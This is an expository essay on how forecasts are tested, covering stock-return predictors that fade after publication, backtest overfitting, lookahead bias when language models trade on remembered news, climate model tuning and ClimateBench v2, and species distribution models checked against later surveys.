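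Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the leading candidates in 2008. For each date, they estimated the relationship using only earlier data, made a forecast for the next period and compared it with the outcome. The usual score for this kind of test is the out-of-sample R²:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts ÷ sum of squared errors of the historical average)

This is the skill score from the first section, with the average of all returns known at the time as the benchmark forecast.

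Most of the variables predicted returns badly, and over the previous thirty years they had often failed even on the data used to fit them. Much of their remaining success came from the years around the oil shock of 1973–1975. An investor who used these forecasts to move in and out of the market would not have gained from them.

Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov repeated the exercise with 29 newer variables from 26 papers, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the variables were no longer statistically significant in the full data, even though it included the years originally studied. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. At most nine or ten of the 29 remained, and only a few did reasonably well both in and out of sample.

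A useful variable can still have a negative score, because the forecaster has to estimate the strength of the relationship from limited data. With n past observations, the error in that estimate lowers the expected score by roughly 1/n. A variable that truly explains 4% of the variation in yearly returns would have an expected score of about zero with 25 years of data, and about 3% with a century. The historical average is a hard benchmark to beat partly because it requires little estimation.

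John Campbell and Samuel Thompson made a related defence in 2008. They ruled out forecasts that made no economic sense, such as that shares would return less than safe government debt. With these limits, many variables beat the historical average, though only slightly. A score of 0.005 on monthly returns looks negligible beside the climate projections' average of 0.69 against "no change" (a score that used unsquared errors), but an investor can act on the forecast every month, which makes a small amount of skill more useful. For a market with a typical ratio of return to risk, Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that using a forecast with this score could raise the investor's average gain by more than a third, before trading costs and partly by taking more risk.

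### Predicting which shares will do better

Other predictors rank companies against one another. One of the best known is momentum, the tendency of shares that rose over the past year to keep outperforming for some months. To test such a predictor, researchers usually form an imaginary portfolio that buys the shares with the best forecasts and bets against those with the worst. The difference in return between the two groups is the predictor's profit, which doesn't depend on whether the whole market rises.

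David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) followed 97 stock-return predictors from academic papers through three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of that study's data and its publication, and the years after publication. Average returns were 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication than in the original data. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original data would, with those declines, have earned 0.74% a month in the gap and 0.42% afterwards.

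The 26% decline in returns before publication roughly measures how much luck or trying many ideas had inflated the original results, since most traders had not yet read the paper. Some had probably seen drafts, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on that effect. They attribute the further decline of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. The increase in trading in the affected shares after publication supports this explanation, as does the smaller loss of predictive power among shares that are costly or risky to trade.

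In 2020 Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 predictors in 39 countries and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading preserved the returns elsewhere. If the original results had mostly been luck, the predictors should have performed poorly in other countries too, so this evidence counts against luck as the main explanation. Other changes in the American market, such as much cheaper trading, may also have contributed to the decline there.

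Researchers have disagreed more sharply about how many predictors were real to begin with. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 of them while limiting the influence of tiny companies, and 65% failed to reach ordinary statistical significance. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023) examined 153 predictors and concluded that about 82% replicated. They also found that the predictors generally worked in data from 93 countries.

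Part of the difference comes from the method. Jensen and colleagues measured each factor's return after removing the effect of the overall market. They then estimated all the factors together, starting from the assumption that each had no effect and using the results for similar factors to adjust each estimate. If ten related measures of whether a stock is cheap all predict higher returns, the evidence for each one is stronger. This is reasonable when the measures have a common economic cause, although similar measures also benefit from luck in the same years.

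Their result is compatible with McLean and Pontiff's, because a predictor's return can fall by 58% and still be distinguishable from zero over several decades. But Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov (2023) estimated that the average investor could expect only about 0.04% a month from a typical published predictor, after allowing for trading costs, the decline after publication and the faster markets of this century. Most of the patterns were probably real, but few now offer much to investors who learn of them from a journal.

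### Why known patterns fade

In 1970 Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. In such a market, nobody can use public information to earn more than a fair reward for the risk they take. Testing whether a market is efficient is difficult because it requires a theory of what the fair reward is. If cheap shares return more than expensive ones, the market may be mispricing shares, or the cheap ones may carry a risk that the theory doesn't include.

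Returns after publication help to separate the explanations.

| Source of the original pattern | After the original data end | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | disappears | stays absent |
| Mispricing | continues | shrinks as traders exploit it |
| Reward for risk | continues | mostly continues |

McLean and Pontiff's averages fit a mixture of the three kinds of decline. The test is much weaker for a single predictor, because a few bad years can look like any of them.

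Traders remove a mispricing by trading on it. Suppose a share costs $100, similar shares return 6% a year, and a newly published pattern correctly implies that this one will be worth $110 in a year. Traders buy it until the price reaches about $103.80, where the remaining return is also 6%. The share can still reach $110 as forecast, but people who buy it at the new price no longer earn an unusually high return.

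Anyone who owned the share before the traders arrived gains nearly 4% at once. As investors put money into a pattern, its record can therefore look better than ever while its future return falls. An investor who relies on the last few years of results may buy at the worst time.

Swedroe, in *Active Management’s Persistent Failure*, adds that professionals now mostly trade against one another and have fewer amateurs to profit from. He also argues that research has reclassified what used to look like skill as exposure to known types of risk, which investors can buy cheaply. He reports that the share of funds with statistically significant alpha has dropped from about 20% to below 2%. Swedroe is a committed advocate of index-style investing, and such counts depend on the disputed methods described above, but their direction agrees with the scorecards.

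The erosion should not be complete. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices perfectly reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, and the information would not get into prices. Some reward therefore has to remain for the people who do the research. This is consistent with the finding that some managers have skill before fees but their investors receive little of the benefit after fees.

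### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Philosophers call this kind of feedback reflexivity. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, defines it roughly as theorising about something in a way that influences the thing itself. A forecast that an unpopular candidate will win an election may prove false because it brings the opponent's supporters out to vote. A rumour that a bank is failing can come true because it makes depositors rush to withdraw their money.

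Northcott argues that reflexivity is a less serious obstacle to prediction than it seems. Breeding has changed dogs enormously, yet breeders can roughly predict what their choices will produce. Invasive plants do not react to ecologists' theories, but ecologists still cannot reliably predict which invasions will succeed. The bigger problem, which he calls fragility, is that nobody can predict when a relationship will hold.

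Stock-return predictors tend to weaken after publication, and some weaken much faster than others. A fund manager can allow for the average decline by, for example, planning on less than half of the published return. But a manager has to choose particular predictors, and nobody knows in advance which will vanish within two years and which will last for decades. By Northcott's argument, the decline would be manageable if traders responded the same way each time.

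Emissions policy can respond to forecasts, although carbon dioxide itself does not. Suppose a modeller projects 3°C of warming by 2100 if emissions keep growing. Governments then cut emissions because of the projection, and the world warms by 2°C. If the projection is scored without regard to its assumption about emissions, it is wrong by 1°C because governments acted on it.

The ozone layer is a similar case. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the gases. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without those restrictions and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would have gone by 2065. Nobody can check that figure against observations, but chemists can check whether the same kind of model gives the right amount of ozone for the gases that people did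 release.

The restrictions also counted against Hansen's 1988 Scenario B, which lost marks partly because governments had acted on a different group of scientists' forecast.

Hausfather and colleagues' adjustment for forcing largely removes this kind of error from a climate projection's score. Researchers can't make a similar adjustment for a stock-return predictor because nobody records how much money is traded on each pattern. The nearest substitute is perhaps the foreign markets that Jacobs and Müller studied, where traders may have responded less.

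Northcott gives an example of how reflexivity can be used as an excuse. In April 2020 a journalist asked Britain's health secretary whether Covid deaths could stay below 20,000. He replied that predictions were impossible because the outcome depended on how the public behaved. Northcott objects that this answer makes it impossible to hold a policy to account. The health secretary could have given one figure for good compliance with the rules and another for poor compliance, as climate modellers give separate projections for different emission scenarios.

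Even a projection with clearly stated assumptions becomes harder to test if governments act on it. If emission cuts halved the warming rates projected by two competing models, they would also halve the gap between those rates, and the 27-year test described earlier would take 42 years. No one could directly test what the models project for a world with very high emissions. Cuts in air pollution can instead make models easier to tell apart, as with Models A and B earlier.

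Climate policy usually changes temperature much more slowly than traders change prices. Power stations and cars last for decades, and the oceans delay the response further, so the policy response to a projection for the next ten or twenty years can do little to make it wrong. A forecast about one species can change the outcome faster. If ecologists predict that a rare bird will disappear within twenty years and a government responds by protecting the bird's last forest, its survival will be counted as a forecasting error unless the ecologists wrote down how much forest they expected to remain.

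## Tests on past data: hindcasts, backtests and ancient climates

A climate modeller can simulate the whole twentieth century in a few weeks or months, and an investor can run a trading rule over twenty years of prices in seconds. Good results are hard to interpret because the people who built the model or rule had access to the same past data. They may have kept whichever version fitted best, adjusted the parameters to improve the fit, or trained the model on text that describes the outcome. If they did any of these things, the past data are no longer an out-of-sample test.

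### The best of many worthless rules

Investors usually judge a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the yearly standard deviation of that excess. It is the information ratio with a safe asset in place of the index. If a rule is worthless, its measured Sharpe ratio over y years of data will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √y.

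Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out what to expect when a researcher tries N independent worthless rules and keeps the best one:

best Sharpe ratio ≈ (0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(eN))) ÷ √y

In this formula, e is 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With ten rules, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.963) is 1.79. After one year of data, the best rule has an expected ratio of 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. The same formula gives the other figures below.

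| Worthless rules tried | Best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

The American stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio is roughly 0.4. Someone who tests 45 worthless trading rules on twenty years of prices can expect to find one that seems to beat it.

Bailey and colleagues also generated 1,000 days of random prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the month to buy or sell, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall, which made 8,800 combinations. The best rule entered on the 11th business day, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test, which ignored the other 8,799 combinations, gave less than a 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was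 below zero. Many of the combinations were nearly identical, and the best rule did about as well as the formula predicts for the best of 100 independent rules over four years.

The usual precaution is to hold out part of the data and try the chosen rule on it afterwards. But a worthless rule has a 5% chance of passing a hold-out test at the 95% level, so a researcher who tests 20 such rules should expect one to pass. *FAQs on backtest overfitting* gives this as perhaps the main reason the method fails. Researchers also tend to know roughly what the market did in the years they held out. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results for the following six months. This was a forecast made before the results were known, like the old climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored.

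A better correction is to count the attempts and raise the pass mark to match. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports strategies tested over 139 days after 545 trials of various kinds. Correcting for those trials put the pass mark at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close. The correction depends on an accurate count, but Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report how many rules they tried.

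Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had large language models search for trading strategies using software that logged every attempt, which removed the need to trust the researcher. None of the strategies survived correction for the number of attempts and a check on later data, although simply holding the market did. Gencay then planted a rule that secretly used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed all the statistical corrections for overfitting, because those corrections detect luck, not the use of future data.

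### Language models whose training included the outcome

A language model can gain the same unfair advantage by accident. On 29 July 2020, shares in Kodak rose by as much as 318% after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama 3.3 the company's name, its stock symbol and that date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Its training text ran to December 2023 and almost certainly included news stories about the jump. A backtest that gives the model the previous day's Kodak headline and asks for a forecast may therefore be testing its memory rather than its ability to forecast.

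To see how much this matters, Gao and colleagues had the model rate news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company. In the years its training text covered, each step up in the rating was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This effect was about a third larger when the model's recall of that company and date was one standard deviation stronger. In 2024, after the training text ended, stronger recall no longer made a significant difference.

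Trading programs built on language models have shown larger drops. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five of them on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. They compared the middle of 2021 with the second half of 2024 because the market rose 13% to 14% in each. Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4 and all five programs used the same model. But the researchers also asked GPT-4o and two rival models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, and average scores ranged from 85% to 93% by type of question.

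*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison, using twelve small language models that differ only in when their training text ends. Each was trained from scratch on web pages collected up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. A portfolio based on the models' ratings of headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when each model rated only headlines from the year after its training ended, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated the whole period. Knowledge of the future raised the ratio by about 14%, much less than the fall in *Profit Mirage*. Small models probably memorise less, and rating headlines gives them less opportunity to use what they remember than trading famous companies does. The ratio of 3.20 also suggests that headlines contain real information about the next day's return, though the cost of trading every day would reduce the profit.

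A program can make money without picking shares well. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tested language models on Chinese shares, found that most of their returns came from movements in the whole market and in broad types of share. Stock selection had almost no effect on one model's returns and lowered the returns of all the others.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call the problem a trap, because long backtests are contaminated and the clean period after a model's training is too short to be reliable. They propose asking the model what it would answer from memory alone and subtracting that from its forecast. For the most affected of five models, this cut average backtest returns for 2010–2020 by 67%. It also raised the correlation between eleven models' rankings in those years and their rankings in 2025 from 0.78 to 0.85. But one year of returns is a weak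 check, since by the earlier arithmetic even a good stock-picker needs about 16 years to show skill. Companies replace their language models well before then, every year or so, which makes picking stocks with a language model a climate-like task in Thompson and Smith's terms.

### Tuning a climate model

Climate modellers cannot avoid using the past to build their models. Their approximate formulas for clouds contain parameters that measurements don't fully determine. Before making projections, modellers adjust these parameters until the simulated planet is in energy balance without any forcing and roughly resembles the real one. The balance matters because, in the two-layer model with a λ of 1.13, an imbalance of 1 watt per square metre would eventually warm the planet by 0.9°C, which is most of the warming humans have caused so far. Because modellers tune the parameters this way, a realistic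 average temperature is not evidence that the model is right.

Some modellers also tune their models to match the observed warming. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described doing this with the climate model of the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg. The previous version had warmed too much over the twentieth century, so they changed how clouds behaved in the model until its climate sensitivity was about 3°C. They cited a survey in which 35% of climate modellers rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive when developing a model, while 30% would not consider it at all.

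Because Mauritsen and Roeckner disclosed that they tuned the new model to match the century's warming, readers know to give it little credit for the match. It is harder to know how much credit to give when a group says it did no such tuning. If the group built two versions and dropped the one that warmed too much, it still used the record of past warming to choose its model.

This is still a milder problem than backtest overfitting. A search program can try thousands of trading rules in an afternoon, whereas a full climate simulation takes so much computing time that modellers can run only a few of each version. Energy conservation also limits what they can adjust, while a trading rule can depend on any day of the month. But modellers know in advance the answer they want, so one or two adjustments may be enough to get it.

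### Sensitivity and air pollution

Models can also match the century's warming without direct tuning if higher sensitivity goes with more cooling from air pollution, as in the hypothetical Models A and B. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in eleven real models that had simulated the twentieth century. Total human-caused forcing differed between them by a factor of two, and the models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from pollution, whose assumed cooling effect varied threefold.

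This could have arisen without anyone intending it. A group whose model combined high sensitivity with weak pollution cooling would have seen far too much warming in its hindcast and kept working on the model. The models that reached publication were the ones in which sensitivity and pollution cooling roughly offset each other.

Cleaner air might make it possible to distinguish such models within ten years. Suppose that over the next decade greenhouse gas forcing grows by 0.5 watts per square metre and the pollution effect shrinks by a quarter. Total forcing then grows by 0.675 watts per square metre in Model A and 0.85 in Model B. Dividing by λ + γ gives 0.34°C of extra warming in Model A and 0.57°C in Model B.

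### Measurements that seemed to predict sensitivity

Climate scientists have also tried to use measurements of the present climate to judge which models to believe about the future. They look across models for a feature of the present climate, such as the amount of low cloud over tropical oceans, that is related to the models' climate sensitivity. Then they measure that feature in the real world and use the relationship to estimate the real sensitivity. They call this an emergent constraint.

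The risk is the same as with trading rules, because researchers can test many features on only a few models. Suppose a researcher tests 100 features that have nothing to do with sensitivity. With 24 independent models, the strongest correlation with sensitivity should be about 0.5 by chance. If the 24 models are equivalent to only eight independent ones, as Pennell and Reichler estimated, it should be about 0.8, which could easily be mistaken for a real relationship.

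Peter Caldwell and colleagues ran such a search in 2014, automatically checking 41,741 relationships. Once they allowed for the similarity between models, chance could explain all the relationships. They concluded that such searches can suggest ideas, but physical reasoning must then confirm or reject each one.

Constraints found in one generation of climate models can be tested on the next. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues applied 11 published constraints, most of them found in models from around 2011, to models released from about 2019. Nearly all the relationships weakened, many of them greatly, and the ranges they gave for climate sensitivity became 51% wider on average. Stock-return predictors also weaken after publication, but partly because traders act on them. Climate models have no similar effect, so either the original relationships were partly luck or the new models treat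 clouds differently. Schlund and colleagues thought the change in clouds was more likely to be the main reason. That explanation still leaves the constraints in doubt, because real clouds may differ from those in both generations of models.

### High-sensitivity models and the last ice age

Several of the newer models have climate sensitivities above 5°C, outside the range of 2 to 5°C that the IPCC considered very likely in 2021. City planners and insurers who use climate models have to decide how to handle these high estimates. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) describes several options, including keeping every model, dropping those outside the IPCC's range, and looking at what happens at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reaches it.

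Jiang and colleagues prefer to weight models by how well they match observations. They fitted a line relating temperature to total carbon dioxide emissions in each of 37 models, then gave more weight to models whose lines agreed with observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024. Their estimate of the warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide is higher than the IPCC's and less uncertain. The method avoids relying on expert opinion about which models are too extreme, but it depends heavily on nine yearly temperatures. The last two include the jump that began in 2023, and if much of that jump was internal variability, the method has given some models extra weight for matching temporary warmth.

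The last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, offers a much larger change to test against. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world was then about 5 to 7°C colder than now, with carbon dioxide at around 190 parts per million. The carbon dioxide figure comes from air bubbles trapped in ice, and the temperature estimate comes from proxies, natural records of past temperature such as pollen and the chemistry of tiny shells. The ice age lasted long enough for the climate to settle, so the cooling equals the forcing divided by λ. If the forcing from low carbon dioxide, ice sheets and dust was about −8 watts per square metre, a climate sensitivity of 3°C implies 7°C of cooling and a sensitivity of 5.2°C implies 12°C.

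CESM2, an American climate model with a sensitivity of about 5.2°C, failed this test. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under ice-age conditions and got more than 11°C of global cooling. This was far too much to be consistent with the proxies, and more than the model's previous version produced. They attributed the difference to clouds amplifying temperature changes in the new version, and concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high.

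The failure also led Zhu and colleagues to find errors in how the model simulated clouds. In 2022 they reported that an unjustified limit on the number of ice crystals, together with too long a time step in the cloud calculation, caused most of the excess cooling. Correcting both reduced the model's sensitivity to about 4°C. The corrected version still simulated twentieth-century warming well, because weaker cooling from the effect of pollution on clouds offset the lower sensitivity. A test against twentieth-century temperatures therefore could not have exposed the errors.

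Ice-age evidence cannot determine climate sensitivity precisely. If the forcing was only −6 watts per square metre, a sensitivity of 4°C would give 7°C of cooling and fit the proxies, but a sensitivity of 5.2°C would still give 9°C. Clouds and sea ice may also respond differently in a cold world than in a warm one, and ice sheets cooled some regions far more than others. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues found that accounting for this uneven cooling lowers estimates of climate sensitivity.

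The test also works only once for each model. Zhu and colleagues used the ice-age climate to choose their corrections, so the corrected model's better simulation of that climate is not independent evidence for it.

### ClimateBench v2

In *ClimateBench v2.0*, Watson-Parris and colleagues combine several of these tests in a standard set for any climate model, whether it is based on physical equations or learned from data. They designed the tests around the single task of projecting regional temperature and rainfall in 2050, relative to 1995–2014, for a given path of emissions.

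| Tier | Compared with | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | physical laws and well-understood responses | without forcing, the planet gains or loses less than 0.5 watts per square metre; land warms more than sea |
| II | mainly observations since 2015 | temperature, rainfall, sea ice, sunlight reflected to space |
| III | climates unlike today's | the last ice age; simulated futures |

A model must pass every applicable Tier I test before it can receive a score. One test is meant to catch the trade-off between sensitivity and pollution. Modellers run the model with air pollution as the only human influence, and the resulting forcing must be between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre. When Watson-Parris and colleagues tried the tests on 60 existing models, they found that run published for only 12 and everything Tier I requires for only seven.

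Tier II tests models on the period after 2014, when the standard historical simulations for the current models end. This period is the best observed ever and contains nearly a third of all warming to date. Watson-Parris and colleagues call it an acceptably independent test for those models. It isn't perfectly independent, since many groups finished their models several years after 2015 and knew about the record heat of 2016. Under Tier II, new models must not use observations after 2014 in training or tuning.

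Each model supplies at least three runs, and for each month or year the score is

average distance from the runs to the observation − half the average distance between runs

Lower scores are better. If three runs give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5°C and the observation is 0.6°C, the average distance to the observation is 0.2°C and the average distance between runs is 0.13°C. Subtracting half the second from the first gives a score of 0.13. Over many observations, this penalises a model whose runs are too far from the observations, too similar or too scattered. The published skill score is relative to the median existing model, which gets zero.

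On global temperature, individual models score from −2.6 to +0.7. A forecast of no warming scores between −1.5 and −1.8, and the worst models score lower, mostly because they warmed too fast. A simple two-layer model, tuned to observations up to 2014, scores 0.3 to 0.4, higher than the median full-scale model. All the full-scale models underestimate the growth in the planet's net energy gain from 2015 to 2024 by about half.

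These example scores use a temperature record that ends in 2022, just before temperatures jumped, so later data may change the assessment of the fast-warming models. The simulations also leave out the cleaner ship fuel and the Hunga Tonga eruption mentioned earlier, so some of the error attributed to the models may come from missing forcing.

### What ten years of observations can tell about 2050

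Watson-Parris and colleagues also estimated how much temperature data since 2015 can improve projections for 2050. They treated a run of a full-scale climate model, NorESM2-LM, as the real world, and used a much simpler model to infer climate sensitivity and the strength of pollution cooling from that run's global temperature. With temperatures up to 2014, many combinations of the two fitted equally well, and the projections for 2050 spanned nearly 1°C. Adding 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the projected warming by 42% to 54%, depending on which of three runs they used. It also moved the central estimate close to the correct value.

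That cut in variance reduces the standard deviation by 24% to 32%. Nearly all the information came from how warm the eleven years were on average compared with earlier decades. The trend within them was too noisy to help.

Watson-Parris and colleagues describe the figures as an illustration of the mechanism. They left only two quantities uncertain and treated pieces of evidence that share a baseline as independent, which probably makes the record look somewhat more informative than it is. The real climate may also differ from the simple model in ways that NorESM2-LM does not.

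They also warn against using the recent warming to rank models, because it is a single number. If greenhouse gases and other forcings caused 0.40°C of warming over the period, but a run of El Niños raised the observed figure to 0.50°C, a model that projected 0.55°C would appear better than one that projected exactly 0.40°C. ClimateBench therefore uses the figure only to flag models that are inconsistent with it. Agreement with the recent record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection for 2050, and it is still a hypothesis that models with good Tier II scores will also do well in 2050.

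Tier III requires every model that can simulate the last ice age to do so. Two other periods are optional. One is about 127,000 years ago, when changes in the Earth's orbit made the world around 0.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. The other is 6,000 years ago, when rain reached much of the Sahara. Successive generations of models have made the Sahara too dry in that period, which suggests a persistent fault in how they simulate monsoons. Watson-Parris and colleagues left out much older and hotter periods because nobody knows their greenhouse gas levels and the Earth's orbit at the time accurately enough. As a result, none of the three periods tests how models respond to carbon dioxide well above the pre-industrial level, which is what people most need to know.

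ClimateBench cannot fully avoid the hold-out problem. Its test data are public, so it relies on modellers to declare what they used, and a group could try 50 versions against the recent record and submit the best. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to change part of the test each year and publish separate scores instead of one ranking, which should make this kind of selection harder. Unlike a set of old share prices, the climate record also grows each year with data that no modeller has seen.

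### Climate models learned from data

Most climate models consist mainly of physical equations, but some newer ones learn from past weather or from the output of other models. Extrapolation is harder for the learned models because they have to learn rules such as energy conservation from examples, all of which come from the past climate. A correctly programmed physical model conserves energy at any temperature.

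Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports in *AI and climate modeling update* that learned models of the atmosphere do well at the short-range forecasts they were designed for. But when researchers raise ocean temperatures everywhere by the same amount, the models respond in very different and mostly unreliable ways. Schmidt attributes this to the models learning correlations rather than physics. For example, tomorrow's weather is usually like today's, so a model can learn to keep the air as it was. If the ocean suddenly warms, the model may still do this, whereas a physical model would warm the air. Learned models also don't respond to carbon dioxide and can't simulate an ice age, so Schmidt does not yet regard them as real climate models.

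Warming has already made the climate measurably different from that of a few decades ago. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared temperature, rainfall and two other measures of the atmosphere in 1979–1988 with later periods up to 2025, and found that later periods differed more clearly. They suggest checking how well a learned model handles such a shift by training it on the cooler season and testing it on the warmer one, because the conditions change between seasons while the physical laws stay the same.

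They tried this with up to 200 small neural networks in each of four regions. In three of the regions, the networks that predicted rainfall best across seasons also tended to do best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. The seasonal test is quick and uses real data, so it's a good way to reject weak models. But it can't show how a model would respond to more carbon dioxide, because the level is nearly the same in summer and winter.

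ClimateBench's "perfect-model" experiments do include that response. Researchers treat an existing climate model as if it were the real world. They train a machine-learning model on the climate model's simulation of the past, then have it predict the simulated future under rising greenhouse gases. Because that future has already been simulated, they can score the prediction without waiting until 2050.

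Researchers can also repeat the experiment in different simulated worlds. ClimateBench provides three, with climate sensitivities of about 2.3, 3.6 and 5.2°C. A learned model that only extended the past trend might do well in one of them but would be unlikely to succeed in all three. At present ClimateBench requires only the experiment with CESM2, the most sensitive of the three climate models, so a submission can qualify after being tested on a single simulated future. CESM2 is suitable for this test even though it makes the ice age too cold, because the test is whether a learned model can learn the rules of whichever simulated world it trains on.

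Success in all three simulated worlds would be good evidence that the learning method can extrapolate. The finished model would still have to be trained on real observations, which cover only one world and form a shorter, less complete record than a simulation provides. The simulations may also share faults, such as clouds that respond wrongly to warming, so a method that works in all three may still fail on the real climate.

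## Ecological forecasts checked against later surveys, catches and extinctions

Modellers can score a forecast against a simulated future immediately, but checking it against real changes in where species live requires new field surveys. Volunteers in Britain and the rest of Europe have mapped the same plants, birds and butterflies twice, a few decades apart, so ecologists can fit a model to the first map and test it on the second. Fisheries scientists get a rougher check every few years, when a new assessment revises the previous one. Ecologists still have very little data for checking forecasts of extinctions.

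### How a species distribution model makes a forecast

The usual statistical method for projecting a species' range, outlined in the first section, is the species distribution model. Ecologists divide a country into grid squares and fit an equation that gives the chance of finding the species in a square from the climate alone. For a hypothetical butterfly that does best at an average temperature of 9°C, it might be

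chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2 − 0.5 × (T − 9)²

The ecologist picks a cut-off, say 0.5, and counts every square above it as occupied. This butterfly's range then covers the squares between 7 and 11°C. To make a forecast, the ecologist keeps the equation and replaces today's temperatures with projected ones.

| Square | Temperature now | Chance now | After 2°C of warming | Chance then | Forecast |
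|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern valley | 10°C | 0.82 | 12°C | 0.08 | lost |
| Midland farm | 8°C | 0.82 | 10°C | 0.82 | kept |
| Northern hill | 6°C | 0.08 | 8°C | 0.82 | gained |

Real models use several climate variables and more flexible curves, but they forecast in the same way, and they need the same assumptions.

One assumption is that the species is in equilibrium with the climate, meaning that it lives wherever the climate suits it and nowhere else. But hunting may have removed a bird of prey from places with a suitable climate, and old trees may still stand where it has become too warm for their seedlings. In either case, the fitted curve has the wrong climate limits.

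The forecast for the northern hill also assumes that the butterfly can get there. Modellers usually assume either that a species can reach every suitable place or that it cannot move at all. *Enhancing Species Distribution Models by Considering Dispersal Ability* points out that assuming unlimited movement makes forecasts of future ranges too large and of extinction risks too small.

The model also assumes that the butterfly's relations with other species stay the same. The butterfly can live on the northern hill only if its caterpillars' food plant grows there too. And if a competitor, not heat, keeps the butterfly out of squares above 11°C, it may survive in the southern valley until the competitor arrives.

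These forecasts use differences between places as a substitute for changes over time. Bradter (2022) warns in *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* that this may work only after slow responses to a new climate have finished, and that forecasters rarely consider how many years that takes.

### Predicting where species are and predicting where they change

In *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time*, Rapacciuolo, Roy and colleagues (2012) tested such models on 1,587 plants, 183 birds and 53 butterflies, using 2,808 squares ten kilometres across. They fitted nine types of model to the earlier distribution maps (1968 to 1972 for birds), used the later climate to forecast where each species would be found, and compared the forecasts with maps made 20 to 40 years after the first.

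The main score was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen occupied square above a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models averaged 0.85 on the maps they were fitted to and 0.76 on the later ones. Ecologists would normally call the later score fair. Averaging the forecasts of seven of the model types gave good or excellent scores for 60% of the species.

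But on average 87% of squares had not changed, meaning that a species was still present or still absent. The models correctly predicted 75% of the unchanged squares and 51% of the changed ones, where tossing a coin would have got 50%. They were right on 55% of range expansions and 48% of contractions, the changes that matter most to conservationists.

The obvious benchmark is the old map, which was still correct for about 87% of squares. The averages above imply that the models were correct for roughly 72%. Measured by the share of squares wrong, the models' skill relative to the map was 1 − 28/13, or about −1.2. This comparison is a little harsh, because the old map gets every changed square wrong and the ecologists had not chosen their cut-offs to maximise the number of correct squares. Still, a planner who wanted to know where a species would be in twenty years would have done better with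 the map.

A forecast that the 500 largest American companies will be the same next year will also be right about most of them. Nobody would pay for it, because investors make money by knowing which companies will rise or fall.

The choice of score can also lead modellers to build worse forecasting models. When Rapacciuolo and colleagues added geology and terrain to their models, most of the scores improved, but accuracy on the changed squares fell. Geology and terrain help a model reproduce a map of where species live, but they don't change over thirty years. The team also compared the predicted and observed changes in each species' total range. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.45 for birds with every type of model, and close to zero for plants with nearly every type.

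Errors in the maps may explain part of the failure. Volunteers searched for plants and butterflies more thoroughly in the later surveys, so some apparent expansions only reflect better recording. But the birds had better records, and the forecasts of their range changes were still weak. The models also left out changes in land use, because no detailed national map existed for the earlier years. These changes can affect where species live regardless of temperature, as when birds leave a marsh that a farmer has drained.

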